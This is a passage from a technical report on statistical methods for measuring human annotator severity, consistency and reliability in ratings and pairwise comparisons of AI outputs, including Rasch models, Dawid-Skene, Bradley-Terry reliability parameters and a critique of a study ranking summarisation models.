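If the model predicts a mean rating of 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, a rating of 5 has a z of 2.25 and a z² of about 5. Outfit is the average z² over all of an annotator's ratings, so a few highly unexpected ratings can raise it sharply. Infit gives less weight to ratings the model predicts with near certainty, because a single slip on one of these produces a very large z².

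Infit and outfit should both be close to 1. Higher values mean the annotator is more erratic than the model predicts, and lower values mean the annotator is more predictable. A common rule is to accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, and stricter rules narrow the range to about 0.7 to 1.3. Eckes's graders had infit values between 0.75 and 1.39, so they were mostly consistent even though they differed widely in severity.

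A careful annotator can also have a high value. Someone who prefers brevity in a pool of annotators who prefer detail will give ratings that differ from the model's predictions, but the differences will follow a pattern.

Low values are ambiguous too. Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, a help page for the standard software, says central tendency usually pushes infit and outfit noticeably below 1. But Yue (2011) compared ways of flagging central raters and found that these statistics did poorly at telling them from normal ones. One likely reason is that an annotator who always gives a 3 will be close to the expected ratings when most outputs are mediocre but far from them when many are excellent or terrible. The correlation between the expected rating and the error did better in Yue's comparison. An annotator who avoids the ends of the scale scores weak outputs too high and strong ones too low,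 so this correlation becomes negative.

Separation reliability describes the whole pool. It is the share of the variation in estimated severities that isn't measurement error:

separation reliability = (observed variance − average error variance) / observed variance

If the estimated severities have a variance of 0.5 and the average squared standard error is 0.1, the reliability is 0.8. The name is confusing because a high value means that annotators reliably differ in severity. The reliability for Eckes's graders was 0.98. A value near 0 can mean that the annotators are equally severe, or that each supplied too few ratings to show a difference.

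### How thresholds show centrality

The basic model gives all annotators the same thresholds, so it assumes that they use the scale in the same way apart from severity. A common extension gives each annotator their own thresholds, and the spacing of these thresholds shows which annotators favour the middle of the scale.

On a scale from 1 to 3, an annotator with thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5 gives a 2 about 45% of the time to an output for which quality, difficulty and severity cancel out. With thresholds of −2 and 2, the figure is 79%. Widely spaced thresholds therefore indicate centrality, because quality has to change a lot before the annotator stops favoring the middle category.

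Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who used this version of the model for AI-written summaries, correctly take a large standard deviation of the thresholds as a sign of centrality. But a few lines earlier they write the opposite, that raters who avoid high or low categories have thresholds that are close together. Uto and Ueno explain in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation* that a category becomes more likely as the gap between the thresholds on either side of it grows. In their example on a five-point scale, moving the thresholds around the middle category from 0 and 0.5 to −1 and 1, along with a small shift in the lowest threshold, raises the probability of a 3 at the centre of the scale from 34% to 54%.

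The standard deviation of the thresholds also grows when the thresholds are badly estimated. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish interpret one annotator's very large values for many of the systems compared as central tendency. But they caution that many of the centrality estimates came from small samples, so noise could explain some of the extreme values.

Harsh annotators don't necessarily show centrality, the tendency to overuse the middle of the scale. Eckes and Jin (2021) estimated severity and centrality in two sets of writing scores and found a moderate correlation between them in one set and none in the other. Centrality also changed how examinees ranked, so correcting for severity alone can leave some of the distortion in place.

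### Linkage

Suppose one group of annotators rates outputs 1 to 50 and gives them an average of 4.0. A second group rates outputs 51 to 100 and gives them an average of 3.0. The second set of outputs may be worse, the second group may be harsher, or both. In the Rasch model, adding the same number to the quality of outputs 51 to 100 and to the severity of the second group leaves every probability unchanged, so the ratings don't show which explanation is correct.

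Linkage solves this problem. If both groups also rate the same ten outputs, and the second group scores them 0.8 points lower, then severity accounts for roughly 0.8 of the one-point gap and quality for the other 0.2. If Ana rates some of the same outputs as Ben, and Ben rates others that Chen also rates, an analyst can compare Ana with Chen through Ben, even if Ana and Chen have no outputs in common.

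More ratings don't make graders' severity comparable unless shared examinees link the graders. The Council of Europe chapter compares several plans for ten examinees and four graders. In one, nine examinees have a single grader each and the tenth has all four, which is enough to place everyone on one scale. Another plan has more ratings but splits the graders into two pairs that share no examinees, so nobody can compare severity across the pairs. Software may still report a severity for every grader, because fixing the average severity or adding a prior picks one of the explanations that fit the ratings equally well.

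A connected design can still depend on a single grader. In Eckes's data, one grader scored two essays from each of the other seventeen graders' piles. Without that grader, the others would have formed three disconnected groups, so comparisons between the groups depend on one person's consistency.

For AI outputs, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five annotators per output, with overlap between the sets of outputs that different people rate. Their own data had less overlap, with 371 summaries rated by at least two people. Because they fitted a separate model for each of 19 systems, each model had an average of about 20 shared summaries to link up to fifteen annotators. They consider this linkage sufficient, partly because different people also rated summaries of the same articles.

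In datasets with one annotator per prompt, such as PRISM and Anthropic's 2022 data, no two annotators rate the same answers. An analyst could still compare annotators' severity using their ratings of the same language models, by assuming that each model's answers are equally good on average for everyone. That assumption is doubtful in PRISM because people wrote their own prompts, and some will have asked harder questions than others.

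### What a severity estimate can miss

Even with perfect linkage, severity is measured relative to the pool of graders. The two harshest graders in Eckes's data agreed well with each other and had severities of 2.09 and 2.40. If they had been the only graders, their severities would have been about −0.15 and 0.15, and both would have looked neutral. For the same reason, ratings alone can't reveal a bias that all annotators share. To detect it, developers need some outputs with proper scores known from another source, such as a panel of experts.

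Eckes also tested whether individual graders were harsher on some criteria than on others by adding an interaction term between grader and criterion. In 18.5% of the 54 grader-criterion combinations, severity differed noticeably from the grader's overall level, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Researchers can use similar terms to test whether an annotator's severity drifts over time or is greater for refusals than for other answers.

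Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that the same annotator's severity varied with the system that wrote the summary. This could mean that people react differently to different systems' styles, but small samples would produce some variation even if severity never changed.

Severity also may not be a constant shift, even on the logit scale. Wang and Shah assume only that each reviewer gives a higher score to a better item. One reviewer's 0.2 might then be equivalent to another's 0.1, and the first reviewer's 0.3 to the other's 0.9. If two such reviewers each score a different item, it seems impossible to learn anything about which item is better.

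Wang and Shah prove that it is possible to do slightly better than guessing, provided chance decides who gets which item. No fixed rule, such as always picking the item with the higher score, can guarantee this. A rule with some randomness can. It picks the higher-scored item with probability

(1 + w) / 2, where for example w = gap / (1 + gap)

so a larger gap between the scores makes that choice more likely.

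In the earlier example, answer A has a quality of 4.0 and answer B has 3.5, and the two annotators have leniencies of −1 and +0.5. If the harsh annotator gets A, B leads by 1 point and the rule correctly picks A 25% of the time. If the harsh annotator gets B, A leads by 2 points and the rule picks A 83% of the time. The rule is right 54% of the time on average, whereas always picking the higher score would be right exactly half the time. The rule works because the better answer's lead in one assignment is always larger than any lead the worse answer has in the other.

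The gain is small, and the method doesn't estimate anyone's severity. But it shows that scores contain information beyond each person's ranking, even when nothing is known about how people use the scale. Wang and Shah had peer review in mind and caution that people's scores in quick crowdsourced tasks may not even match their own rankings.

### Models with more detail

The basic Rasch model and the version with separate thresholds both assume that all annotators are equally consistent. An earlier model by Uto and Ueno drops this assumption but gives every annotator the same spacing on the scale. They then propose a generalised model that lets annotators differ in severity, consistency and use of the scale.

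Consistency enters as a slope that multiplies the whole right-hand side of the formula. An annotator with a high slope switches sharply from one category to the next as quality rises, while one with a low slope often gives different ratings to equally good outputs. Unlike comparisons, ratings make it possible to distinguish a central annotator, who compresses the scale and keeps giving 3s, from a noisy one, who spreads ratings across it.

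Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) also account for rating order in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*. In their model, a subject's score can depend on how good the previous subject was. For example, a decent answer may look poor right after an excellent one. The slope can also change smoothly during a session, which would capture learning or fatigue.

| Model | Severity | Own use of the scale | Own consistency | Order of rating |
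|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic many-facet Rasch | Yes | No | No | No |
| With separate thresholds | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Uto and Ueno, earlier model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Uto and Ueno, generalised model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mignemi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each feature added to a rating model requires more data from each annotator. Uto and Ueno use Bayesian estimation, which starts from a prior assumption about likely values and so keeps sparse data from producing extreme estimates. They report that it works with as few as 30 examinees, 3 tasks and 5 raters. Mignemi and colleagues applied their model to judgements of smells and to clinical assessments, but did not test it on ratings of AI outputs.

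### Experts or scoring machines

These models all treat annotators much like test questions, so each annotator's rating counts as new evidence about the output. The hierarchical rater model instead assumes that every output has one ideal rating, which a perfect scoring machine would give. The first level connects the output's quality to this ideal rating, and the second describes how each annotator's leniency and unreliability move the actual rating away from it.

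The choice between the basic Rasch model and the hierarchical model affects how much information an extra annotator adds. If ten people rate one answer, the Rasch model treats their ratings as ten pieces of evidence about its quality, and the uncertainty keeps shrinking as more people rate it. In the hierarchical model, the ten ratings help to estimate the answer's ideal rating, which is only one observation of its quality. When ten annotators all react to the same confident tone, the Rasch model will understate the uncertainty in its estimate. Mignemi and colleagues address this within the Rasch family by adding a term for each combination of subject and item, which all raters share.

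Linacre, in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, argues that real raters fall between the two views, since organisations tell them both to use their expertise and to conform. He objects that the hierarchical model measures leniency in raw points, as though the scale were a ruler. A very lenient rater's most probable rating could then lie above the top of the scale. Linacre says the model leaves out these impossible categories, which makes lenient raters look more lenient than they are. He developed the rival many-facet model and was commenting on early versions of the hierarchical model.

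### How groups use a scale of harm

In safety data, "severity" often means how harmful something is, not how harshly a person scores. Mishra and colleagues use it this way when they ask whether higher scores from a group of raters correspond to more serious violations, without assuming that all groups perceive harm on one common scale. Their reference labels, which mark each item as harmful or not, come from either trained raters who follow guidelines or the rest of the crowd.

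The first measure, monotonic precision area, is based on the share of items at each score that are harmful according to the reference. It is high if this share rises with each higher score. The second, weighted recall area, is in effect the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A group can do well on the second and badly on the first if it separates harmful from harmless items but uses the intermediate scores unsystematically.

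Mishra and colleagues found this pattern in ratings of AI-generated images on a scale from 0 to 4. With the trained raters as the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision but about the same weighted recall as other groups. Groups of Black raters scored lowest on both measures when the reference was the rest of the crowd, but not when it was the trained raters. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines covered harms to marginalised groups better than the crowd's judgement did.

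A low value therefore shows a mismatch with the chosen reference, not necessarily poor judgement. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups. They also criticise item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model, for placing everyone's perceptions on a single scale, which makes a group that sees harm differently appear only as misfit or error.

### Cautions for AI data

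Adding a slope for each annotator's consistency changes what an adjusted score means. In the basic Rasch model, outputs with the same total from the same annotators get the same estimate. With slopes, annotators whose ratings track the model's estimate of quality more closely count for more, so two outputs with equal totals can get different estimates. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) describes the same effect in benchmarks, where two AI models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates because they missed different questions. In preference data, this weighting can disadvantage minorities, because an annotator with unusual but stable tastes may look inconsistent and lose influence.

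Estimation can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six AI benchmarks, which typically have far more questions and fewer test-takers than human exams. Classical estimation methods could become too slow or demanding to run on large benchmarks. Faster methods ran but could rank models unreliably when there were few models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed.

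Jiang and colleagues studied AI models answering questions, but data from people rating outputs can be just as lopsided, with thousands of outputs and a dozen annotators. Before relying on severity estimates, an analyst can simulate ratings from annotators with known severities, using the real pattern of who rated what, and check whether the fitted model recovers those severities.

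## How are unreliable annotators found in pairwise comparisons?

A pairwise comparison records only which answer won, so analysts can't judge an annotator by the average or spread of their scores. They can still count how often an annotator shows certain habits, ask the same question twice, and compare the annotator's choices with other people's.

### What choices reveal

If answers appear in random order, an annotator who looks only at quality should pick the first about half the time. Over 100 pairs, the number of first picks will usually fall between 40 and 60. Among Zhao and colleagues' art experts, the highest rate of first picks was 70%. With a random order, an annotator would reach that rate by automatically picking the first answer in 40% of pairs and judging the rest fairly.

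Tie rates depend on how big a difference an annotator needs before naming a winner. If h is that threshold, one simple model is

P(prefers A) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − h) and P(prefers B) = σ(r(B) − r(A) − h)

with the remaining probability going to a tie. For two equally good answers, an annotator with h = 0.5 calls a tie 24% of the time, and one with h = 1 does so 46% of the time. A high tie rate can reflect caution, or a wish to get through the work quickly. Cautious annotators should call most of their ties on pairs that other people also find close.

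Annotators can contradict themselves by judging the same pair differently on two occasions, or by preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A. Someone who guesses will produce such a cycle in a quarter of triples on average. A careful annotator can produce one too, for instance by comparing A with B on accuracy but C with A on tone.

The most common check is how often an annotator agrees with the majority, but this rate is inflated when the annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. Three annotators guessing at random between two responses would each match the majority 75% of the time. Analysts should leave out an annotator's vote before comparing it with the others.

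The table shows roughly what to expect from four kinds of annotator when the responses are shown in random order, nobody marks ties and the other annotators mostly agree with each other.

| Annotator | Picks the first answer | Repeats the choice when the order is swapped | Agrees with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first | 100% | Never | 50% |
| Reverses the labels | 50% | Usually | Rarely |
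| Likes short answers in a pool that likes long ones | 50% | Usually | Rarely, when lengths differ |

Someone who misread the instructions and marks the worse answer every time can look almost the same as someone with unusual tastes.

### The Dawid-Skene method

Majority voting gives every annotator the same weight. In 1979, Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the correct labels and each annotator's error rates together, without an answer key.

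Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen each judge the same ten pairs. In every pair, call the majority's choice A.

| Number of pairs | Ana | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A | A | B |
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 1 | A | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | A |

In a simplified version, each annotator has a single error rate, and either answer is equally likely to be the better one before anyone votes.

1. **Estimate the labels.** Start with the majority vote, which makes A the better answer in all ten pairs.
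2. **Estimate the error rates.** Measured against those labels, Ana and Ben are each wrong once (10%) and Chen is wrong seven times (70%).
3. **Estimate the labels again, using the error rates.** Take the pair in which Ana and Chen chose A and Ben chose B. The odds that A is better are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 0.43, a probability of 30%. Ana's and Ben's votes cancel, and Chen's vote for A now counts against it.
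4. **Repeat until the numbers settle.** Each pair now counts partly towards A and partly towards B, according to these probabilities.

| Round | Ana's and Ben's error rate | Chen's error rate | Probability of A when Chen and one other chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| Second | 11% | 84% | 16% |
| Final | 11% | 89% | 11% |

Chen's labels are as informative as the other two annotators' labels if the analyst reverses his. Two of the ten majority labels have also changed.

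The full method gives each annotator separate error rates for pairs where the first answer is better and pairs where the second is. This distinguishes a habit of choosing by position from guessing, because someone who always picks the first answer is never wrong when the first is better and always wrong when the second is.

The ten pairs are equally consistent with Chen being right 89% of the time and Ana and Ben reversing their labels. The method reaches the other conclusion because it starts from the majority vote. It also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so people who share a mistake will look reliable. And it needs several labels on each pair, which many preference datasets don't have.

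### A reliability parameter for each annotator

A reward model can connect annotators who never judged the same pair, because it scores all the answers. Analysts can therefore add a reliability parameter β_j for annotator j to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(annotator j prefers A) = σ(β_j × (r_A − r_B))

This is the same formula as for annotators who stretch or compress the scale, except that β_j can now be zero or negative. If A's reward is 2 points higher than B's, an annotator with β_j = 1 chooses A 88% of the time. One with β_j = 0 is guessing and chooses A half the time, and one with β_j = −1 chooses A 12% of the time.

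An annotator with a low positive β makes most of their mistakes on close pairs. Crowd-BT, an older model, instead gives each annotator a fixed chance of flipping the label, however obvious the pair is. This describes a careless annotator better than one who can't see small differences.

To fit the model, a program can estimate the rewards with β fixed, then estimate each annotator's β with the rewards fixed, and repeat. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) takes the sign of each β from the sum of r(chosen) − r(rejected) over that annotator's comparisons. Somebody who keeps choosing the item with the lower estimated reward gets a negative β, and their future choices then count as evidence for the item they rejected. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also adds rater quality to the Bradley-Terry model, but starts from a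 prior assumption about that quality.

### Why the model needs a constraint

Only the product of β and the reward gap affects the choices. A gap of 1 judged by an annotator with β = 1 and a gap of 2 judged by an annotator with β = 0.5 both give a probability of 73%. Doubling every reward and halving every β therefore leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the estimates are not unique without a constraint.

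Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by giving the rewards an average of zero and a root-mean-square of 1. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the largest absolute value of β to 1. The choice between these constraints is arbitrary, but it changes the size of the rewards, so a developer who switches may also need to adjust τ.

Neither constraint determines whether the rewards have the right sign. Multiplying every reward and every β by −1 doesn't change the predicted choices, but a policy trained on the reversed rewards would learn to produce the worst answers. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, once the scale is fixed, the data determine everything except this reversal and a constant added to all rewards. Their proof requires that comparisons link all the items and that shared pairs link all the annotators whose β isn't zero. To choose the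 right sign, a developer needs either some trusted answers or the assumption that reliable annotators outnumber reversed ones.

### Tests of the model

Shejole and colleagues tested their method on two datasets of choices by real crowdworkers, none of whom judged AI outputs. In one, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 workers made 11,763 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read. These judgments can be checked against the ages of the people pictured and the passages' standard reading levels.

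| Model | Pairs of faces in the right order | Pairs of passages in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry without reliability | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| Shejole and colleagues | 79.2% | 69.6% |

Estimating reliability made almost no difference for faces and improved accuracy by up to 2 points for passages. One likely reason for the small effect on faces is that the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed questions with obvious answers. The new method's clearest advantage over an earlier one that fits the same formula was speed. On the faces, it took 7 seconds and the earlier method took 83, with nearly identical accuracy.

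One experiment added simulated spammers to the face data to test the models on a worse pool of workers. Some spammers guessed, some always picked the same side and some reversed their labels. As simulated workers rose to 44% of the pool, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model's accuracy dropped substantially, while the models with a β for each worker did best. The added workers never became a majority, so the experiment didn't test whether the method could learn reversed rewards.

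Shejole and colleagues tested models on simulated workers only, none of whom reversed labels. The models with reliability parameters did better than those without when data was plentiful, but slightly worse when comparisons were scarce. An annotator who supplies only a few comparisons may get a low β by chance.

Hosseini and colleagues tested what happens when reversed annotators outnumber reliable ones, using only simulated annotators. They trained a reward model on the choices of four annotators, each of whom judged different pairs, and ran each mix of annotators 200 times. When all rewards started equal, the first update was in effect a vote. The model learned the right direction in every run with three reliable annotators and one reversed, but in no run with one reliable and three reversed. When the rewards started from large random values, the model learned the right direction in only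 36% of runs, even with three reliable annotators.

They also trained policies for simulated robots and walking figures. In a task that involved sweeping an object into a hole, one annotator out of four with reversed preferences kept the success rate near zero when they treated all annotators alike in training. With a β for each annotator, the success rate reached about 85%, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. When the fourth annotator guessed instead of reversing, every method learned something, and using a β for each annotator helped less.

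A consistently reversed annotator was often more useful than one who guessed, because the model can flip reversed labels but can't recover information from guesses. But when the simulated annotator reversed labels only a quarter or half of the time, β ended up near zero or slightly positive, so those labels had little influence. The simulation doesn't show how common reversed annotators are among real people.

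Hosseini and colleagues describe two 2026 methods for language models, RE-PO and RGPO, that estimate each annotator's reliability and use it to weight policy updates.

### Hidden test questions

A developer can check annotators without relying on the majority's answers by mixing in questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recruited 90 annotators through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each annotator chose the safer AI answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were tests, and annotators who got both right earned a bonus.

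For 45 annotators, the two test pairs looked like the other pairs but had a clear answer. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction, such as to select Response 2. The researchers then compared the two groups' accuracy on the remaining seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

| Type of test | Accuracy of annotators who passed | Accuracy of annotators who failed | Difference |
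|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that tests resembling ordinary pairs identify careful annotators better than tests containing an instruction. That is plausible, because annotators can easily spot and follow an instruction without reading either answer. But the advantage is only 4.1 points, and its sampling error is at least 5 points, with 45 people answering seven questions in each group. The experiment therefore can't establish which type is better.

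Two questions are also too few to screen individual annotators. Someone who guesses gets both right a quarter of the time, and a careful annotator who misjudges 5% of pairs fails about 10% of the time. With 20 questions and two mistakes allowed, the guesser almost never passes and the careful annotator passes 92% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred.

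Liu and colleagues also analyse how annotators respond to the test. An annotator who expects to pass comfortably can reduce their effort until passing is no longer certain. If effort stayed fixed, a longer test would quickly make the result almost certain, but in this model the variance of the result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

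Finding questions whose answers are certain is the harder problem. Liu and colleagues select the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts check them. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched the recorded preference on more than 90% of its most confident pairs. But Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses can be a poor guide to which pairs people disagree on. Without the expert check, a test built from these pairs could fail annotators for disagreeing with the people whose preferences were used to train the existing model.

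### When the majority is only a majority

Dawid-Skene and the models with β both estimate reliability by comparing each annotator's choices with a shared answer, which mostly reflects what other annotators chose. There is a correct answer when annotators compare the ages of faces or the reading levels of passages, but there may be no fact about whether a long response is better than a short one.

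Suppose most of a pool likes detailed answers and Dana likes brief ones. On 60% of pairs, the answers are about equally long and she agrees with the other annotators. On the remaining 40%, she picks the shorter answer and they pick the longer one. Dawid-Skene would estimate her error rate at about 40%. It weights each vote by log((1 − error rate) / error rate), so her vote would count for less than a fifth as much as that of an annotator with a 10% error rate. She would lose influence even on pairs where the only difference is a factual mistake.

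If length differed in 70% of pairs, her estimated error rate would be 70%, and the method would invert her labels. When she correctly rejected a false answer, her vote would count slightly in that answer's favour. A negative β can have the same effect. Allowing negative values helps recover labels from people who misunderstood the task, but it makes the mistake worse when the annotator understood the task.

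*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tests methods for filtering out unreliable annotators in subjective labelling tasks, though not specifically in pairwise comparisons. One method, MACE, estimates the probability that each annotator gives the true answer instead of spamming. The researchers ranked annotators by estimated reliability and removed the lowest. The filters often removed people who disagreed with the others and left spammers in. This is direct evidence for the objection that such methods mistake disagreement for unreliability. The experiments with simulated spammers can't settle whether it is right, because their designers decided in advance which annotators were wrong.

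Models can account for annotators' preferences. Shejole and colleagues describe one such model, BARP, which adds a bias towards certain groups of items instead of multiplying the whole reward gap. Adding the earlier term for length, c_j × (length_A − length_B), to the model with β would give Dana a negative c and let her keep a high β. This works only for features the analyst thought to include, and only if each person has made enough comparisons to estimate their c.

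A developer can also run two simpler checks. If Dana makes the same choices when she sees pairs again in the opposite order, she is neither guessing nor picking by position. If she also passes hidden factual questions, she hasn't misunderstood which label means "better". An annotator with low agreement who passes both checks probably has different preferences, so a developer should look at what the annotators disagree about before removing anyone.

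### If everyone shifts together

Agreement checks can also fail when annotators share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could change what annotators prefer. People who read distressing material for hours might start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If annotators work for the same company under the same conditions, many could shift in the same direction and still agree with one another.

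This hypothesis has a plan for an audit, but nobody has measured the effect. The supporting evidence about strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and little of it comes from people who compare chatbot answers.

In a made-up example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 20% of labels come from annotators under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The overall preference for that answer then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points. If that preference started at 50%, the Bradley-Terry reward gap moves from 0 to 0.12.

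More labels collected under the same conditions won't remove this shift, even if annotators make their choices independently. Correlation between their choices is a separate problem that makes the data less informative than they look. For example, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

Annotators may agree more often when they all shift toward the same bias. If every annotator goes from choosing the comforting answer half the time to choosing it 65% of the time, the chance that two of them agree rises from 50% to 54.5% (0.65² + 0.35²). Dawid-Skene would treat the new majority as correct, and an annotator whose judgement hadn't changed would look less reliable than before.

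Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that the more distressing content annotators have seen, the more they prefer validating answers. Only companies with individual annotators' records can test this. Outsiders can examine the others in part, for example by checking whether some models offer more validation on prompts about loss or loneliness but not on neutral ones. Such a pattern wouldn't establish the cause, since a company may have deliberately trained its model to respond that way.

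An auditor with access to the data could use timestamps and the share of sensitive prompts in each annotator's recent work to look for preferences that drift during a session or change for many annotators at once. If the drift disappeared after accounting for the topics, the models being compared and changes to the instructions, that would count against the hypothesis that distressing material alters annotators' preferences. A stronger test would show annotators the same ordinary pairs before and after a work shift, and randomly assign some annotators to shifts without distressing material.

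## Do adjusted scores lead to different conclusions from raw scores?

Adjusting scores for severity matters to a developer only if it changes a decision, such as which model to release or which answers to train on. In the German exam that Eckes analysed, adjustment changed the final level of about one examinee in six. Few researchers have made the same comparison for AI outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish made it with ratings of news summaries, and adjustment changed which model ranked first.

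### A different winner

The ratings come from OpenAI's evaluation for Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarisation. Fifteen trained annotators scored summaries from 1 to 7 for content coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 language models of various sizes and settings, a set of human-written reference summaries, and the lead-3 baseline, which copies an article's first three sentences. There were 6,312 ratings. Where two people had rated the same summary, their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy.

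Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish ranked the sources by their raw means and then by two statistical models. The partial credit model, an extension of the Rasch model, accounts for differences between the four criteria but does not account for who gave each score. The many-facet Rasch model adds a severity parameter and a set of thresholds for each annotator.

| Scores used | Order of the leading models |
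|---|---|
| Raw means | T5, then a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on news summaries, then a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback |
| Partial credit model | T5, then the 6.7-billion human-feedback model, ahead of the news-trained one |
| Many-facet Rasch model | The 6.7-billion and 1.3-billion human-feedback models, then T5 and the news-trained model |

T5 is an 11-billion-parameter model that also learned from news summaries. Its raw mean fell between those of the human-written references and lead-3. After the adjustment for annotators, the two human-feedback models scored above the references and every other model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that developers who rely on raw means might choose a worse system.

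Annotator 10 contributed a lot to this. Annotators 4, 10 and 12 were relatively harsh, while 2, 6 and 8 were lenient. Annotator 10 also had very widely spaced thresholds for many of the sources, which suggests centrality, a tendency to score near the middle of the scale, and stood apart from the other fourteen on a plot of average severity and centrality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that the annotators who rated the larger human-feedback model scored harshly, and that annotator 10 also showed centrality. The Rasch model therefore attributed some of the human-feedback model's low scores to the annotators and raised its estimated quality. For models with no training in summarisation, the annotators' severities were scattered around zero, and these models stayed near the bottom in all three rankings.

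### Did severity cause the change?

Part of the reordering appeared before the analysis accounted for annotator severity. The larger human-feedback model overtook the news-trained one in the partial credit model, which has no term for severity. This is probably because the scale changed. Most annotators gave a lot of 7s, and on a logit scale the step from 6 to 7 can count for much more than the step from 4 to 5. A source with many near-perfect summaries and a few bad ones could gain from that, regardless of who rated them.

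The design should also have limited the effect of annotator severity on comparisons of raw means. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report that most annotators who rated an article scored all 19 of its summaries, so a consistently harsh or lenient annotator should have shifted all 19 scores by about the same amount. Leniency could explain why some sources looked strong only if lenient annotators had supplied a larger share of those sources' ratings than of the others'.

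The reported counts are inconsistent, so it is hard to tell how unequal the shares were. At 19 ratings per article, 6,312 ratings could cover at most 332 articles, but the paper reports 639. Either many annotators skipped some of the summaries, which would make the imbalance possible, or one of the counts is wrong.

A more serious problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate Rasch model for each source. Each fit needs its own zero point, usually set by making the annotators' average severity zero. (Setting average quality to zero instead would have given all 19 sources the same mean quality.) Suppose one pair of annotators rates one source and a second pair rates another, equally good source. On a common scale, the first pair have severities of 0.5 and 1.5 and the second pair have −1.5 and −0.5. Separate fits would turn both pairs into −0.5 and 0.5. The first pair's extra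 harshness, 2 logits on average, would then count as lower quality in the first source, so the adjustment would leave in place the bias it was meant to remove.

If the same fifteen people rated every source, the zero points would match better, and separate fits could correct for a harsh annotator who supplied a larger share of one source's ratings. But if everyone rated every source equally often, there would be little to correct.

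The units may also differ between the two fits, because the size of a logit in a Rasch model depends on how consistently people rate. If annotators agree closely about one source's summaries but rate another's erratically, the same difference in quality will span more logits in the fit for the first source. An average of 1.5 logits for one source and 1.2 for the other therefore doesn't show which is better.

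Each fit also had little data. The 6,312 ratings covered 19 sources and 15 annotators, so each annotator supplied an average of about 22 ratings per source, each with four scores. The model had to estimate six thresholds for every annotator from these ratings, although most annotators seldom used the lower scores. Errors in the thresholds can affect the severity estimate, because severity is in effect the centre of the thresholds. If noise raises an annotator's top threshold by 3 logits, the centre of the six rises by 0.5 and the annotator looks harsher. Annotator 10's extreme thresholds could therefore be partly noise and still have changed the ranking.

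Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a single model with the source as an additional facet, but they couldn't estimate it because of what they call identification issues. Such issues would be expected if the model also gives every summary its own quality, because adding a point to a source and taking a point from each of its summaries leaves all the predictions unchanged. A simpler option would be to fit one model to all the summaries, with one severity per annotator and no term for the source, and average the summaries' estimates afterwards. All 371 summaries with two or more ratings would then help link the annotators, instead of about 20 in each fit.

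### Short summaries

Summary length is another possible explanation for the human-feedback models' ranking. These models were trained to summarise Reddit posts, and their news summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on news. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) cautions that this difference makes the two groups hard to compare directly. Its plot of scores against length suggests that the human-feedback models would have scored higher if their summaries had been longer.

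OpenAI's web article about the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that the larger human-feedback model's summaries were rated higher than the human-written references after controlling for length. This agrees with part of the adjusted ranking, but it is weak support for the Rasch analysis because both results come from the same evaluation and the length correction does not adjust for annotator severity.

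The two corrections could overlap. The instructions told annotators to mark a summary down for leaving out important information, and short summaries leave out more. If annotator 10 took that instruction more seriously than the others, this would appear as extra severity towards the human-feedback models. The fitted model would then remove a reasonable judgement along with any bias. Whether the human-feedback models' summaries deserve the higher adjusted score depends on whether a developer wants short summaries.

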